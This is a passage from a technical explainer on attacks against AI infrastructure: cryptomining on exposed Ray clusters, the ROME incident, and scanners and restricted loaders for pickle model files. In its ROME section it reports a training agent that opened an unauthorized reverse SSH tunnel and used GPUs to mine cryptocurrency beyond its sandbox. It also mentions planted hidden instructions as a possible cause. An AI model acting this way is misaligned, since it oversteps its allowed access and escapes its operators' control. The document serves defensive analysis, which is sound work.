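Once the attackers had submitted a job to one node, they used Ray's scheduler to reach the rest. Ray can list the active nodes in a cluster and assign a task to a particular one, which is useful when a program needs data stored on that node. The attackers used these features to run their installation script on every node. They didn't have to break into the other nodes, because those nodes accepted tasks from the scheduler.

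Compromised clusters also searched the internet for other open dashboards. They sent each one a small test job that contacted a public testing service, so the attackers could see where their commands had worked. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm, although in their outline the attacker sends the full payload after seeing that the test succeeded. That step may well have been automatic, but the report doesn't establish this.

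The researchers could follow much of this in the dashboards' job histories, which recorded the commands and their error messages. The attackers also read the error messages, and when a command failed for lack of permission, they changed it and tried again. This is much better evidence that people were directing the attack than JFrog got from its decoy machine.

### Signs a defender could look for

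One script counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60% of each from Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the attackers wanted to avoid attention by leaving enough capacity for the owner's work to continue.

The attackers did not keep to this limit everywhere. Several clusters showed 99% CPU use, and in one with more than a thousand nodes, about 60% of the cluster was running at 100%. That cluster's average could have looked fairly ordinary to an administrator, but usage figures for individual nodes would have revealed more.

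The campaign left other traces:

| What the attackers did | What a defender could notice |
|---|---|
| Named miners after system services, such as a DNS filter or a Linux kernel worker | A service that nobody installed, or a "kernel worker" started from an ordinary program file |
| Set machines to fetch and run an updated script every 15 minutes | An unfamiliar scheduled task, with downloads at regular intervals |
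| Encrypted the traffic to the mining pool and sent it through the port for secure websites | A long-lasting connection from a compute node to an address that its work doesn't need |
| Stopped rival miners and other busy processes, and blocked rivals' pools | Training jobs that die without explanation, or new firewall rules that mention mining |
| Kept a reverse shell open for 22 hours | A Python process with an outside connection that outlasts any job the team submitted |
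| Added their own login key to the administrator's account | A key that nobody on the team recognises |

The attackers' removal of rival miners is a particularly useful sign of intrusion because it made them harder to hide. One script targeted every process using more than 25% of the CPU, except the attackers' own miner. Training jobs often use more than that, so failed jobs might be the first sign an owner notices.

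Names and addresses are less useful, because the attackers could change them at the next update. GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025, and they resumed on GitHub five days later. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and they created a new one within two hours. Their general behaviour is harder to change, and other groups share it. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a miner that reached a decoy Ollama server. It limited itself to 50% of the CPU, posed as a kernel worker, and restarted every 15 minutes if someone stopped it.

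Stopping the miner is only a small part of cleaning up, because a scheduled task or disguised service can reinstall it and the attacker may still hold a login key. Rebuilding the affected nodes is safer, and the owner should replace every password and token that was on them.

### Was there a hidden GPU miner?

Lumelsky and Elbaz report a cluster of NVIDIA A100s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs, with 23.9 GB of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU activity. They conclude that the cryptominer XMRig was running on the GPU and hiding its activity from Ray.

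A model waiting for requests would produce the same readings. Its weights stay in GPU memory so that it can answer quickly, but the GPU does no calculations until a request arrives. At two bytes per weight, a model with 12 billion weights takes up about 24 GB. Some model-serving programs also reserve a large block of memory in advance, and a stalled program may keep its memory without doing any work.

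A working miner, though, keeps the GPU busy almost all the time. The standard activity reading covers the whole device, so it should rise whether or not Ray started the program. Ray separately counts the GPUs its jobs have reserved, and that count wouldn't include a miner started outside Ray. The researchers could be right if the 0% came from that count or if the activity reading had failed.

XMRig is also an unlikely choice for mining on GPUs. It needs an extra plug-in to use an NVIDIA GPU, and the researchers don't mention one. The pool they describe was for Monero, which GPUs mine poorly. A list of the processes using the GPU would have largely settled whether XMRig was running on it.

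The evidence for GPU mining is stronger in the second wave of the campaign, after the move to GitHub. That payload checked for an NVIDIA GPU and used Rigel, a GPU miner, and its settings included a pool for Zano, a coin mined on GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a later campaign against servers running ComfyUI, in which attackers used XMRig to mine Monero on CPUs and lolMiner to mine another coin, Conflux, on GPUs. So attackers did try to mine on the GPUs of AI servers, but the 23.9 GB reading is weak evidence of it.

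### How many servers were open?

Lumelsky and Elbaz give two counts of exposed Ray servers, one over 200,000 and the other more than 230,000. The data came from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The researchers acknowledge that some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that security teams set up to attract attackers, but don't estimate how many. They also describe a tenfold increase from the "few thousand" of 2024, but ten times a few thousand is well short of 200,000.

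Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide in late March 2024, when Oligo Security was reporting thousands. Even 315 may be too high, because Censys found a login page on 77% of those hosts and Ray had no login page at the time. Those hosts must have had something in front of the dashboard or been running other software as well.

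Censys's count is 20 months older than the 200,000 figure, and Ray's use grew in between, so the earlier count can't disprove the later one. But a more than 600-fold difference is hard to explain by growth alone. One operator can run many honeypots, and a cloud server that changes its address may be counted more than once. The larger number is best read as a count of addresses that looked like Ray. It is unknown how many were real clusters that would accept a stranger's job.

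### What the mining could earn

A miner's expected income depends on its share of all the mining on the network:

**hourly income = (victim's hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × coins issued per hour × coin price**

Suppose a network issues 20 coins an hour, each worth $100, so its miners together earn $2,000 an hour. A stolen GPU that contributes one hundred-thousandth of the network's hash rate earns two cents an hour. To earn $3 an hour, it would have to contribute 0.15% of the hash rate.

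Lumelsky and Elbaz mention regular payouts but give no amounts, so the formula can't give the attackers' actual income. They also report that the attackers reached first place in a pool of just over 100 miners. In the first campaign, the attackers had ranked 148th of 3,216. Rank only compares an attacker with other pool members, and even first place may not be worth much in a small pool.

Market conditions after Ethereum stopped mining allow a rough estimate of one GPU's mining income. Ethan Vera said that new hardware then made no profit even with electricity at three cents per kilowatt-hour. Some versions of the A100 draw up to 400 watts, which costs 1.2 cents an hour at that price. If Vera meant running costs alone, and if an A100 mined about as efficiently as the cards he had in mind, it would have earned roughly a cent an hour. Renting an A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour, according to Lumelsky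 and Elbaz, or 250 to 330 times as much.

This estimate is several years old, and coin prices and network hash rates have changed since. But even if the true figure today were ten times higher, an A100 would earn 12 cents an hour, and anyone who rented one to mine would still lose about $3 an hour.

Competition keeps mining income low, because new miners keep joining a profitable coin's network until only those with cheap electricity and efficient hardware still make money. A rented A100 is neither cheap nor designed for mining. A thief doesn't pay the rent, so each additional GPU costs the thief almost nothing and even one cent an hour is worth taking.

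The victim can lose far more than the thief gains. A miner that takes 60 A100s for a week uses 10,080 GPU-hours, which earns the thief about $120 at the estimated 1.2 cents per GPU-hour. Renting the same hours would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. The victim loses that much only if it had other work for the GPUs or paid for extra ones. It can end up paying for extra GPUs without noticing, because Ray can add machines automatically when jobs request more capacity.

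Oligo's larger sums are also rental prices. In 2024 Oligo Security valued the machines that attackers might have compromised at almost $1 billion, using AWS prices of up to $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour, for one GPU machine. The attackers earned far less. For the cluster with more than a thousand nodes, Lumelsky and Elbaz give a price of $3 million to $4 million a year. That is less than 50 cents per node per hour, so most of the nodes can't have had an A100. The cluster was probably more useful for mining Monero on CPUs.

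Payouts to cryptojackers are rarely public. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* traced just over 27.88 Monero coins to four wallets of an operator who had infected ordinary PCs since at least late 2023. That would be worth about $2,800 at $100 per coin, or $5,600 at $200. The operator also made money from fraudulent advertising offers and may have had other wallets.

With returns this low, attackers unsurprisingly look for other ways to profit from the same servers. The 2025 group took database passwords and used some of the clusters to flood other websites with traffic. On one server, the group could access 240 GB of a company's source code, models and data. The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) reports that another group was attacking open Ray dashboards and other cloud services around 25 December 2025, a month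 after Ray introduced tokens. That group combined cryptocurrency mining with data theft, extortion and ransomware.

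## The ROME agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training

Unlike in the cases so far, no person decided to install a miner in an incident reported by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, by the team's account. The team was training ROME, a language model with 30 billion weights that does programming work by running commands. Some of those commands opened a tunnel to an outside computer, and others used the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on ROME, covers the incident in two paragraphs, and the press coverage of March 2026 adds almost no evidence.

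### How ROME was trained to use commands

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model gets a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and responds with a tool call, which is text that the surrounding software treats as a request to run a command or edit a file. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Each attempt at a task is called an episode. When it ends, automatic tests check the work, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in successful episodes more likely.

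The commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate them from the rest of the system. The team's sandbox software, ROCK, can create thousands of these environments, reset them and report how much computing power each one uses. ROME's training drew on more than a million recorded attempts, far too many for a person to approve each command.

### From a firewall alert to the agent's logs

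Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Something on them had tried to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected a mistake in its limits on outgoing connections or a break-in.

The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. According to Wang and colleagues, the model's logs for those episodes recorded the agent itself starting the tool calls that led to the connections. The agent had not been asked to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and it didn't need to do either to complete its tasks.

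The logs are much stronger evidence than the timestamps. A large training run has many episodes going at once, so an alert at almost any moment will coincide with some agent running code. The match is stronger evidence if the team traced each alert to the one sandbox that caused it, and its mention of "specific episodes" suggests that it did. But the team has not published the logs or explained how it matched alerts to episodes.

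### The tunnel and the GPUs

The team calls the tunnel the most striking instance. SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. In a reverse SSH tunnel, the inside machine connects out to another computer, as in a reverse shell, and traffic can pass back through the same connection, so someone on the outside computer can reach a service on the inside machine. The tunnel doesn't provide a command line by itself, but it can lead to one if the inside machine accepts logins. Developers also use such tunnels for ordinary purposes, such as showing a colleague a website that is still running on their laptop.

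According to the team, the agent "established and used" a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The firewall raised an alert but evidently did not block the connection. The team doesn't explain who ran the computer at the other end or what went through the tunnel. The agent may not have had an accomplice, because some public services accept tunnels from anyone.

It is less clear how the mining happened. In the team's design, the model runs on GPU workers that are separate from the sandboxes where its commands run, and most programming tasks don't need a GPU. For a command to start a GPU miner, either the sandbox had a GPU attached or the command reached a machine outside the sandbox, which would be far more serious. The team writes that the behaviour went beyond "the bounds of the intended sandbox", which could describe a real escape or just network traffic that the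 sandbox was not supposed to allow.

### Was the agent ROME?

Newspapers all name ROME as the miner, but the two paragraphs in *Let It Flow* mention only "the agent". They are in a part about preparing training data, and they begin with the team generating recorded attempts at tasks. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude and a much larger coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family, had generated some of those recordings.

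The team also mentions reinforcement learning records and behaviour that arose during repeated optimisation. This suggests the model was in training, so it was still most likely ROME or an earlier version of it. If it was an earlier version, the model the team later released had further training and may behave differently.

### What the team has not published

*Let It Flow* leaves out most of the details that could help an outsider decide between the possible explanations for the incident.

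| Missing detail | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|
| The coin and the mining program | Whether the miner was suited to GPUs, and whether it matches a known criminal campaign |
| The mining pool and payout address | Who would have received the coins |
| The amount mined and how long it took | Whether this was a brief attempt or a working operation |
| The number of episodes, and which tasks they involved | Whether the behaviour followed the model or a few contaminated tasks |
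| The commands and the model's text before them | Whether the agent wrote a mining command or installed something that contained a miner |
| An independent review | Whether someone with no stake in ROME would reach the same conclusion |

The team says it statistically analyzed its logs, but it gives only categories of problems and no counts. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the team's account.

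The ROME team hasn't filled these gaps in the press either. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports no immediate reply from the team or Alibaba. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) also reports no immediate reply, including from the lead author, Weixun Wang. The technical report had been public since December 2025 but attracted wide attention only in March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted the passage online.

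The team had some reason to be honest, since it admits to higher costs and to legal and reputational risk. But it is also presenting a new agent, and an agent that starts mining by itself makes a more impressive story than a contaminated package. The logs would be better evidence of what happened than either motive.

### Side effects, or a wish for money

The ROME paper describes the events as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization". It doesn't say that the agent wanted money or more computing power.

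The claim that the agent wanted more resources comes from press coverage. The Block explains the phrase to mean that the agent apparently decided more computing resources and "financial capacity" would help it with its tasks. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) attributes a similar claim to the researchers, but *Let It Flow* does not make it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that AI systems with very different aims will all tend to seek things like money and power because these help with almost anything.

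The paper's wording is partly responsible, because it combines "instrumental", which normally describes something done as a means to an end, with "side effect", which serves no end. But the theory fits these facts badly. Mining uses up computing power, so an agent that wanted more of it would be working against itself. The training rewarded the agent for passing tests, and nothing in the account suggests that it could spend cryptocurrency to pass them. The earnings would also have been tiny. Attempts at tasks can last hundreds of seconds, and at a rough estimate of 1.2 cents an hour for an A100, a ten-minute attempt would earn a fifth of a cent.

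Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useless action without any such motive. ROME's final training method divides an episode into steps, each normally ending in a tool call, and gives each step a share of the credit for the result:

**credit for a step = final reward × γ^*n***

Here *n* is how many places before the end the step came, and γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.9 and a final reward of 1, a step five places before the end gets a credit of about 0.59. The credit does not depend on whether the step contributed to the result. If an agent starts a miner and then repairs the program correctly, the tests pass, and training makes both actions somewhat more likely.

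That would be a side effect in the plain sense, but it isn't a full explanation. If the training had been reinforcing mining, the alerts should have become more frequent, but the team saw no clear pattern over time. More importantly, this kind of training can only strengthen things the model already does, so it can't explain the first mining command.

### Where the first command might have come from

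The simplest explanation is that ROME learned the behavior from its training text. The team trained it on code from about a million GitHub projects and collected examples of terminal use from developer forums. Public code and forums contain plenty of instructions for setting up miners and SSH tunnels. A model that loses track of its task may continue with a familiar sequence of commands, and a system that runs them then opens a real connection. On this view, the team's explanation covers only how training may have preserved the behavior after the model had learned it.

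A weak point in this explanation is that a miner needs a payout address and a tunnel needs a computer that will accept the connection. A model could copy an address from a tutorial or use a public tunnel service, but it is less clear that it could get the tunnel to work.

A compromised dependency would explain the mining more easily. The team automatically built a separate software environment for each task from projects on GitHub, and many such projects install packages from public indexes. In the Ultralytics attack, ordinary use of a library was enough to start XMRig. An agent that installed or ran a package like that would start a miner through its own tool call, even if its instructions never mentioned mining. The traffic would then match the agent's episodes, as the team found, and the logs would correctly show the agent starting the code that led to the mining.

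The tunnel fits this explanation less well. A malicious package can open a tunnel, but the team writes that the agent established and used this one, which suggests that the log contains the agent's commands for doing so. If the log contains only an install command followed by a strange connection, the team overstated what it saw.

Hidden instructions are another possible cause. The team rules out requests in the task prompts, but an agent also reads project files and tool output, and an attacker can put instructions there, as timdedid did with a chat template. The team clearly knew about this route, because it later tested its agents with malicious project files and misleading tool descriptions. It doesn't say whether it checked the original episodes for hidden instructions.

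A human intruder seems less likely. An intruder with access to the servers would have little reason to mine only during particular episodes, and their commands shouldn't appear in the agent's logs. An insider is harder to rule out, because someone who can edit the tasks or the sandbox images can make code run whenever the agent starts work. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

Based on the published evidence, the model most likely produced at least the tunnel commands itself, drawing on patterns in its training text. It is less certain that the model started the mining, because a contaminated package would have left much the same traces. The team could probably settle the question by publishing the commands from even one mining episode.

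Whether this was cryptojacking also depends on who was behind the mining. TechRound quotes a remark from Forbes that you cannot cryptojack yourself, since Alibaba owned the hardware. That is fair if the model acted alone. If the coins were going to a package author's wallet, it was ordinary cryptojacking, carried out through a miner hidden in a package the agent installed.

### What the team changed

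The team responded by changing ROME's training data. It collected and bought examples of security problems, generated more, and sorted them into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within limits set by people, and behaviour that users can't understand or check. It then hid such problems inside ordinary tasks. In one example, a code-editing task steers the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team prepared a safe solution for each task and used these solutions in later training.

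The training may well have helped, but *Let It Flow* does not test whether it did. The published results measure how well ROME writes code, uses tools and searches for information, but not how often it opens unauthorised connections.

ETV Bharat also says that the team hardened its sandboxes, and Axios mentions tighter restrictions. The team describes ROCK's isolation as strong but reports no change to the sandboxes, the firewall or the agent's access to GPUs after the incident. Semafor reports that alarms went off and "ROME was stopped", which makes the episode sound more contained than it was. The team says the violations recurred over several runs before it found the cause.

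Training an agent to choose safer actions makes bad commands less frequent, but it can't guarantee that none will occur. If one episode in 10,000 included a bad command, a million episodes would still produce about a hundred such episodes.

### Nothing for a scanner to find

ROME's commands could do harm only because the team had connected the model to a terminal. Its weights contain no miner and no code that would run when the model is loaded.

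A scanner would find nothing suspicious in such a file, because the same billions of numbers produce both the model's useful commands and any harmful ones. Safetensors and restricted loading don't help either, because nothing goes wrong during loading. File checks could still catch a poisoned package or template if one of those was the cause.

Operators can reduce these risks by limiting what the agent's commands can reach. A sandbox without a GPU can't run a GPU miner, and outbound filtering would have blocked connections to both the mining pool and the computer at the far end of the tunnel. Operators can also check commands before they run. The team's agent program, iFlow CLI, can intercept destructive commands, although it's unclear whether this feature was active during these episodes or would have treated an SSH connection as destructive.

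## Checking a model before loading it and limiting what loading can do

Unlike ROME's mining commands, a payload in a pickle file is there before anyone loads the model, so a scanner can read the file without loading it and warn about dangerous content. A restricted loader opens the file but blocks most function calls, while formats such as safetensors contain no function calls. In tests on hundreds of real models, common scanners missed some malicious files or raised many false alarms. Restricted loaders blocked every malicious file in the tests but also rejected many harmless ones.

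### How a scanner reads a pickle

A pickle file stores the names of the functions it calls, so a scanner can look for those names. The simplest scanners decode the file's instructions in order, without running them, and compare each name they find with a list. Hugging Face does this with *pickletools*, a module that comes with Python.

In the greeting file described earlier, such a scanner would find one name, *print*. The verdict depends on the scanner's list:

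- ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, has a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run shell commands. *Print* does no damage, so the file would probably pass.
- Fickling, from Trail of Bits, has a list of allowed functions and warns about everything else. Models don't need *print*, so the file would fail.
- Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches and also warns about functions it doesn't know.

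A forbidden list can only contain functions that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. To be complete, it would have to cover almost every Python library, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes this as impossible in practice. An allowed list stops a dangerous function even if nobody has studied it. But it also stops unfamiliar harmless functions, so it is only practical if real models use few of them.

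Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories and built a list of the harmless functions in them. A function qualified only if it could not run code, read or change the parts of an object, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of deserialisation. In the company's test, its scanner, Fickling, used this list to catch all the malicious files and pass 99% of the safe ones.

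That test was fairly easy. Trail of Bits made the malicious files itself by inserting payloads into the clean ones, and it doesn't say whether it had also used those clean files to build the list. Models from less popular repositories may need functions that aren't on the list.

A name doesn't show what a file does with the function. Fickling can therefore also trace the instructions with its own version of the pickle machine, which records function calls instead of making them. For the greeting file, the trace would look something like this:

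```python
_var0 = print("hello")
result = "model data"
```

Nothing appears on the screen, because Fickling only records what the real pickle machine would do. A reader can see from these two lines that the call to *print* does not contribute to the result. In a real model the trace can run to thousands of lines, which makes a suspicious line much harder to spot.

Published tests, including some by Trail of Bits and the *PickleBall* researchers, have got malicious files past current scanners.

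### What Hugging Face runs on uploads

Every file on Hugging Face goes through ClamAV, a free antivirus program, each time someone changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has added detection of loading risks in .pt and .pkl files. Hugging Face's page on pickle files still says that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, which is out of date.

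Hugging Face also uses Picklescan to list the functions each pickle file imports, and highlights suspicious ones on the file's page. The company says that this is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions as best it can.

Outside companies also check models. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model to look for malicious use, because such code is not always harmful, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in Keras files as well as pickles, according to a *Third-party scanner* page on that company. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on Hugging Face.

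Running more scanners makes catching a malicious file more likely, but users still have to interpret the results. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

The warnings are often wrong. *DITTO* examined popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 8,859 files with a valid pickle scan from Hugging Face. The scan labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers checked the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of Ultralytics' YOLO models.

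A third of the scanned files carried the "caution" label. Users who see it that often will probably start to ignore it, and may do so even when a file is dangerous.

### How DITTO judges what a function is for

Scanners flag YOLO models because they use *getattr*, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker could use *getattr* to reach something dangerous, but a YOLO model uses it to fetch the method that runs its object-detection layer. A scanner that only checks names can't distinguish between these uses.

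DITTO, a scanner published in October 2026, tries to do so by examining how the file uses each function. It works in four steps:

1. The normal loading software, such as PyTorch, opens the file and finds the pickle inside. DITTO takes over just before the pickle machine would start.
2. DITTO follows the instructions itself. It rebuilds ordinary data, but replaces risky imports, calls and changes to existing objects with placeholders that record what would have happened.
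3. It discards routine records and keeps those connected to functions outside PyTorch's own list of safe functions.
4. A language model reads the remaining records and judges whether the file uses the risky functions to rebuild a model or for something else.

The first step addresses a problem in both the nullifAI and fake Qwen2 cases, where the scanner and the loader treated the same file differently. DITTO avoids most such differences by using the real loader to find the pickle. It guesses which loader to use from the file's extension, and the user has to choose the right one if that guess is wrong.

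The third step cuts the records down to a number the fourth can handle. The average model produced 2,995 records, of which DITTO kept 404. For one malicious file that used *eval* to run code, DITTO cut 258 records to two. Without this step, the average number of false alarms rose from seven to 50, apparently because the language model had trouble separating relevant records from irrelevant ones.

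### How DITTO compared with other scanners

The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They took 336 of the 1,051 files from the *PickleBall* study and collected or built the rest. They ran DITTO three times and averaged the results, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
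|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| Picklescan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling, default list | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 s |

The two error columns leave out files that a scanner failed to read, which makes the older scanners look better than they were. ModelScan missed seven of the malicious files it could read. Its miss rate of 8.4% means that it read only 83 of the 92 malicious files, so it flagged 76, or about 83% of the total. Picklescan's miss rate of zero also leaves out seven malicious files that none of the older scanners could read.

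Fickling's false-alarm rate was 99.5% in *DITTO*, while 99% of safe files passed in Trail of Bits' own test, because the two tests used different lists. *DITTO* tested Fickling's default list, which allows only a few of Python's basic types and so rejects almost any real model. Trail of Bits tested the larger list it had made for machine learning, which is the better choice for checking models.

The comparison is slightly biased against Picklescan because the harmless files included the 21 that Hugging Face's scanner had wrongly flagged as unsafe. These make up about 2% of the harmless files, so removing them would not change the results much.

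A bigger problem is that malicious models are much rarer on Hugging Face than in the test, where one file in 11 was malicious. Suppose someone scanned 105,000 pickle files, 41 of them malicious, matching the numbers in Ali and Case's search, and the error rates in the table held. DITTO would catch all 41 but also raise about 730 false alarms, so only one alarm in 19 would be real. Picklescan would raise about 30,000 false alarms.

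DITTO raises few enough alarms for a security team to check, particularly because each comes with a short record of the suspicious calls, whereas nobody is going to check 30,000. On the test laptop, scanning all 105,000 files would take DITTO about five days and Picklescan about six hours. For one person checking one model, the extra four seconds is hardly noticeable next to the download time.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on its language model. The standard version uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes, but with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were simple demonstrations, such as printing a message through a system command. The smaller model may have classified them as harmless, which is understandable, but a model file should not run system commands.

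The standard version raised 20 false alarms over its three runs. In seven, the language model described normal behaviour but still called the file malicious. In the other 13, the records didn't contain enough information to determine whether the file was malicious. A reviewer should therefore trust the record of calls more than the verdict, especially since the language model reads text that an attacker may have written.

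### PyTorch's `weights_only` setting

A restricted loader doesn't try to work out what a file is for. It carries out the pickle's instructions, but it checks every function name against an approved list and stops with an error if the name isn't there. With PyTorch, a user can ask for this explicitly:

```python
torch.load("model.pth", weights_only=True)
```

The approved list covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild blocks of weights and ordinary containers such as lists and tables. If someone loaded the greeting file this way, PyTorch would refuse to look up *print*, so "hello" would never appear. An ordinary pickle payload that downloads a miner would fail at the same point.

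PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13, in late 2022, but left it off by default. From version 2.4, it warned users that the default would change. In November 2024, mikaylagawarecki announced the change for PyTorch's nightly test builds, and version 2.6, released in January 2025, turned the setting on by default. *PickleBall* dates version 2.6 to November 2024, but that is when the test builds changed.

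In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded a flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The setting restricted pickle instructions, but PyTorch could pass some files to another loader that did not apply the restriction. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

The flaw mainly affected careful users. According to the original report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so people who knew about the danger of pickle would have relied on it. Users of old versions need to update PyTorch as well as turn the setting on. A later memory-corruption flaw in the restricted loader is another reason to update. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added the setting's limitations to the project's security policy and the loader's documentation.

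### Why some libraries turn the restriction off

Some harmless models need functions that PyTorch's list doesn't include. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load with the restriction on. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in the previous month.

The models used 36 functions that weren't on the list, many of them from common libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. PyTorch lets users add functions to the list, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe, and most have no good way to do that. Turning off the restriction is an easier way to get rid of the error message.

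Sometimes a library does this for its users. Flair, a library for analysing text, needs functions outside the list, so its loading code switches the restriction off. One of its models, which finds the names of people and places in English text, has had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. *PickleBall* found the model harmless, but only after a manual review of its instructions and Flair's source code.

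Someone with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch may still load pickles without any restriction if another library overrides PyTorch's safer default with `weights_only=False`. A team can check for this by searching the libraries it uses for that setting.

### How PickleBall makes a list for each library

PickleBall, published in August 2025, tries to solve this problem with a separate list of allowed functions for each library. Its designers reasoned that a harmless model should need only functions that help rebuild that library's models. The library's source code usually shows which functions those are, even if the model's training code is unpublished.

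PickleBall starts with the class that defines the model and reads its code without running it. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves the function that the method returns and examines the types of data that the function needs. Otherwise, it approves the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its parts. It repeats this for every new class it finds.

In the paper's example, a class called Model contains weights of a class called Tensor, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall approves Model and that function. If a pickle that is supposed to contain a Model includes a call to `print`, PickleBall blocks the call.

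The policy has separate lists for what a file may import and what it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 entries, while the call lists had 61 to 64. The call list matters more for security, because importing an approved class does much less than calling a function with arguments that an attacker has chosen.

When a model file references an unapproved function, PickleBall replaces the function with a harmless stand-in and continues loading. It stops the program only if something tries to use the stand-in. Many models contain details left over from training that aren't used when the model runs, and the stand-ins allow these models to load.

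### What PickleBall loaded and blocked

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models, which they found by searching Hugging Face for popular libraries and their models, and on 84 malicious files. Earlier studies of Hugging Face supplied 82 of the malicious files, and the other two were the researchers' own. A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded and then gave the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

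| Tool | Malicious files caught or blocked, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

ModelTracer loads a file and monitors what the file does, but it raises an alarm for only a few kinds of activity. For example, it missed files that read or wrote data on the disk.

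*DITTO* later reported that one of the 84 files labeled malicious appeared harmless when run in a sandbox. The two restricted loaders had therefore blocked 83 malicious files and one more harmless one. This hardly affects the comparison, but it shows that even specialists find it difficult to label these files correctly.

PyTorch's loader did worse here than in the wider survey, where it refused at least one model in only 15.4% of repositories. The difference comes from the choice of models. All 95 models it refused came from four libraries, including Flair and the two YOLO libraries. It refused every model from those four and loaded every model from the other 12.

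YOLO models also made up 44 of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall rejected. According to *PickleBall*, these files sometimes put the library's name in front of a component's name and sometimes omit it, so the name in the file doesn't match the name in the policy. *DITTO* attributes the rejections to YOLO models' need for unusual or potentially harmful functions such as *getattr*. Both explanations may be true, but the first problem would be much easier to fix.

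The other seven failures had three causes. Three speech models and one Flair model used information that someone had attached after creating them, which PickleBall could not predict from the class's code. Another speech model needed a function from an older version of its library. Two text-to-speech models loaded correctly but while running opened a second pickle file that the policy didn't cover. PyTorch's loader had accepted both, so PickleBall is not better than it in every case.

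### What PickleBall costs and assumes

PickleBall increased loading time by 2.62% on average, with a median of 1.75%, or 0.42 milliseconds. The slowdown may be larger in practice, because the researchers compared PickleBall with the version of pickle written in Python, while Python normally uses a faster version written in C. Comparing the same kind of code is reasonable, but ordinary users would be giving up the faster version. For most models, reading gigabytes of weights from disk probably takes so long that the difference doesn't matter.

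Making a policy took between 9 and 30 seconds per library. A policy only has to be remade when the library changes, so a library's developers could publish one with each release. The process isn't fully automatic yet, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis tool could read it. They also used PyTorch's own approved list for parts of PyTorch that the tool couldn't analyse.

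PickleBall doesn't guarantee that the approved functions are harmless in every combination, so an attacker might find a way to misuse functions that a model legitimately needs. The researchers didn't know of any such attack and left the question for future work.

PickleBall also depends on the library being safe. A policy made from a poisoned library, such as the altered Ultralytics releases of December 2024, could allow the attacker's functions.

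### Why safetensors has nothing to call

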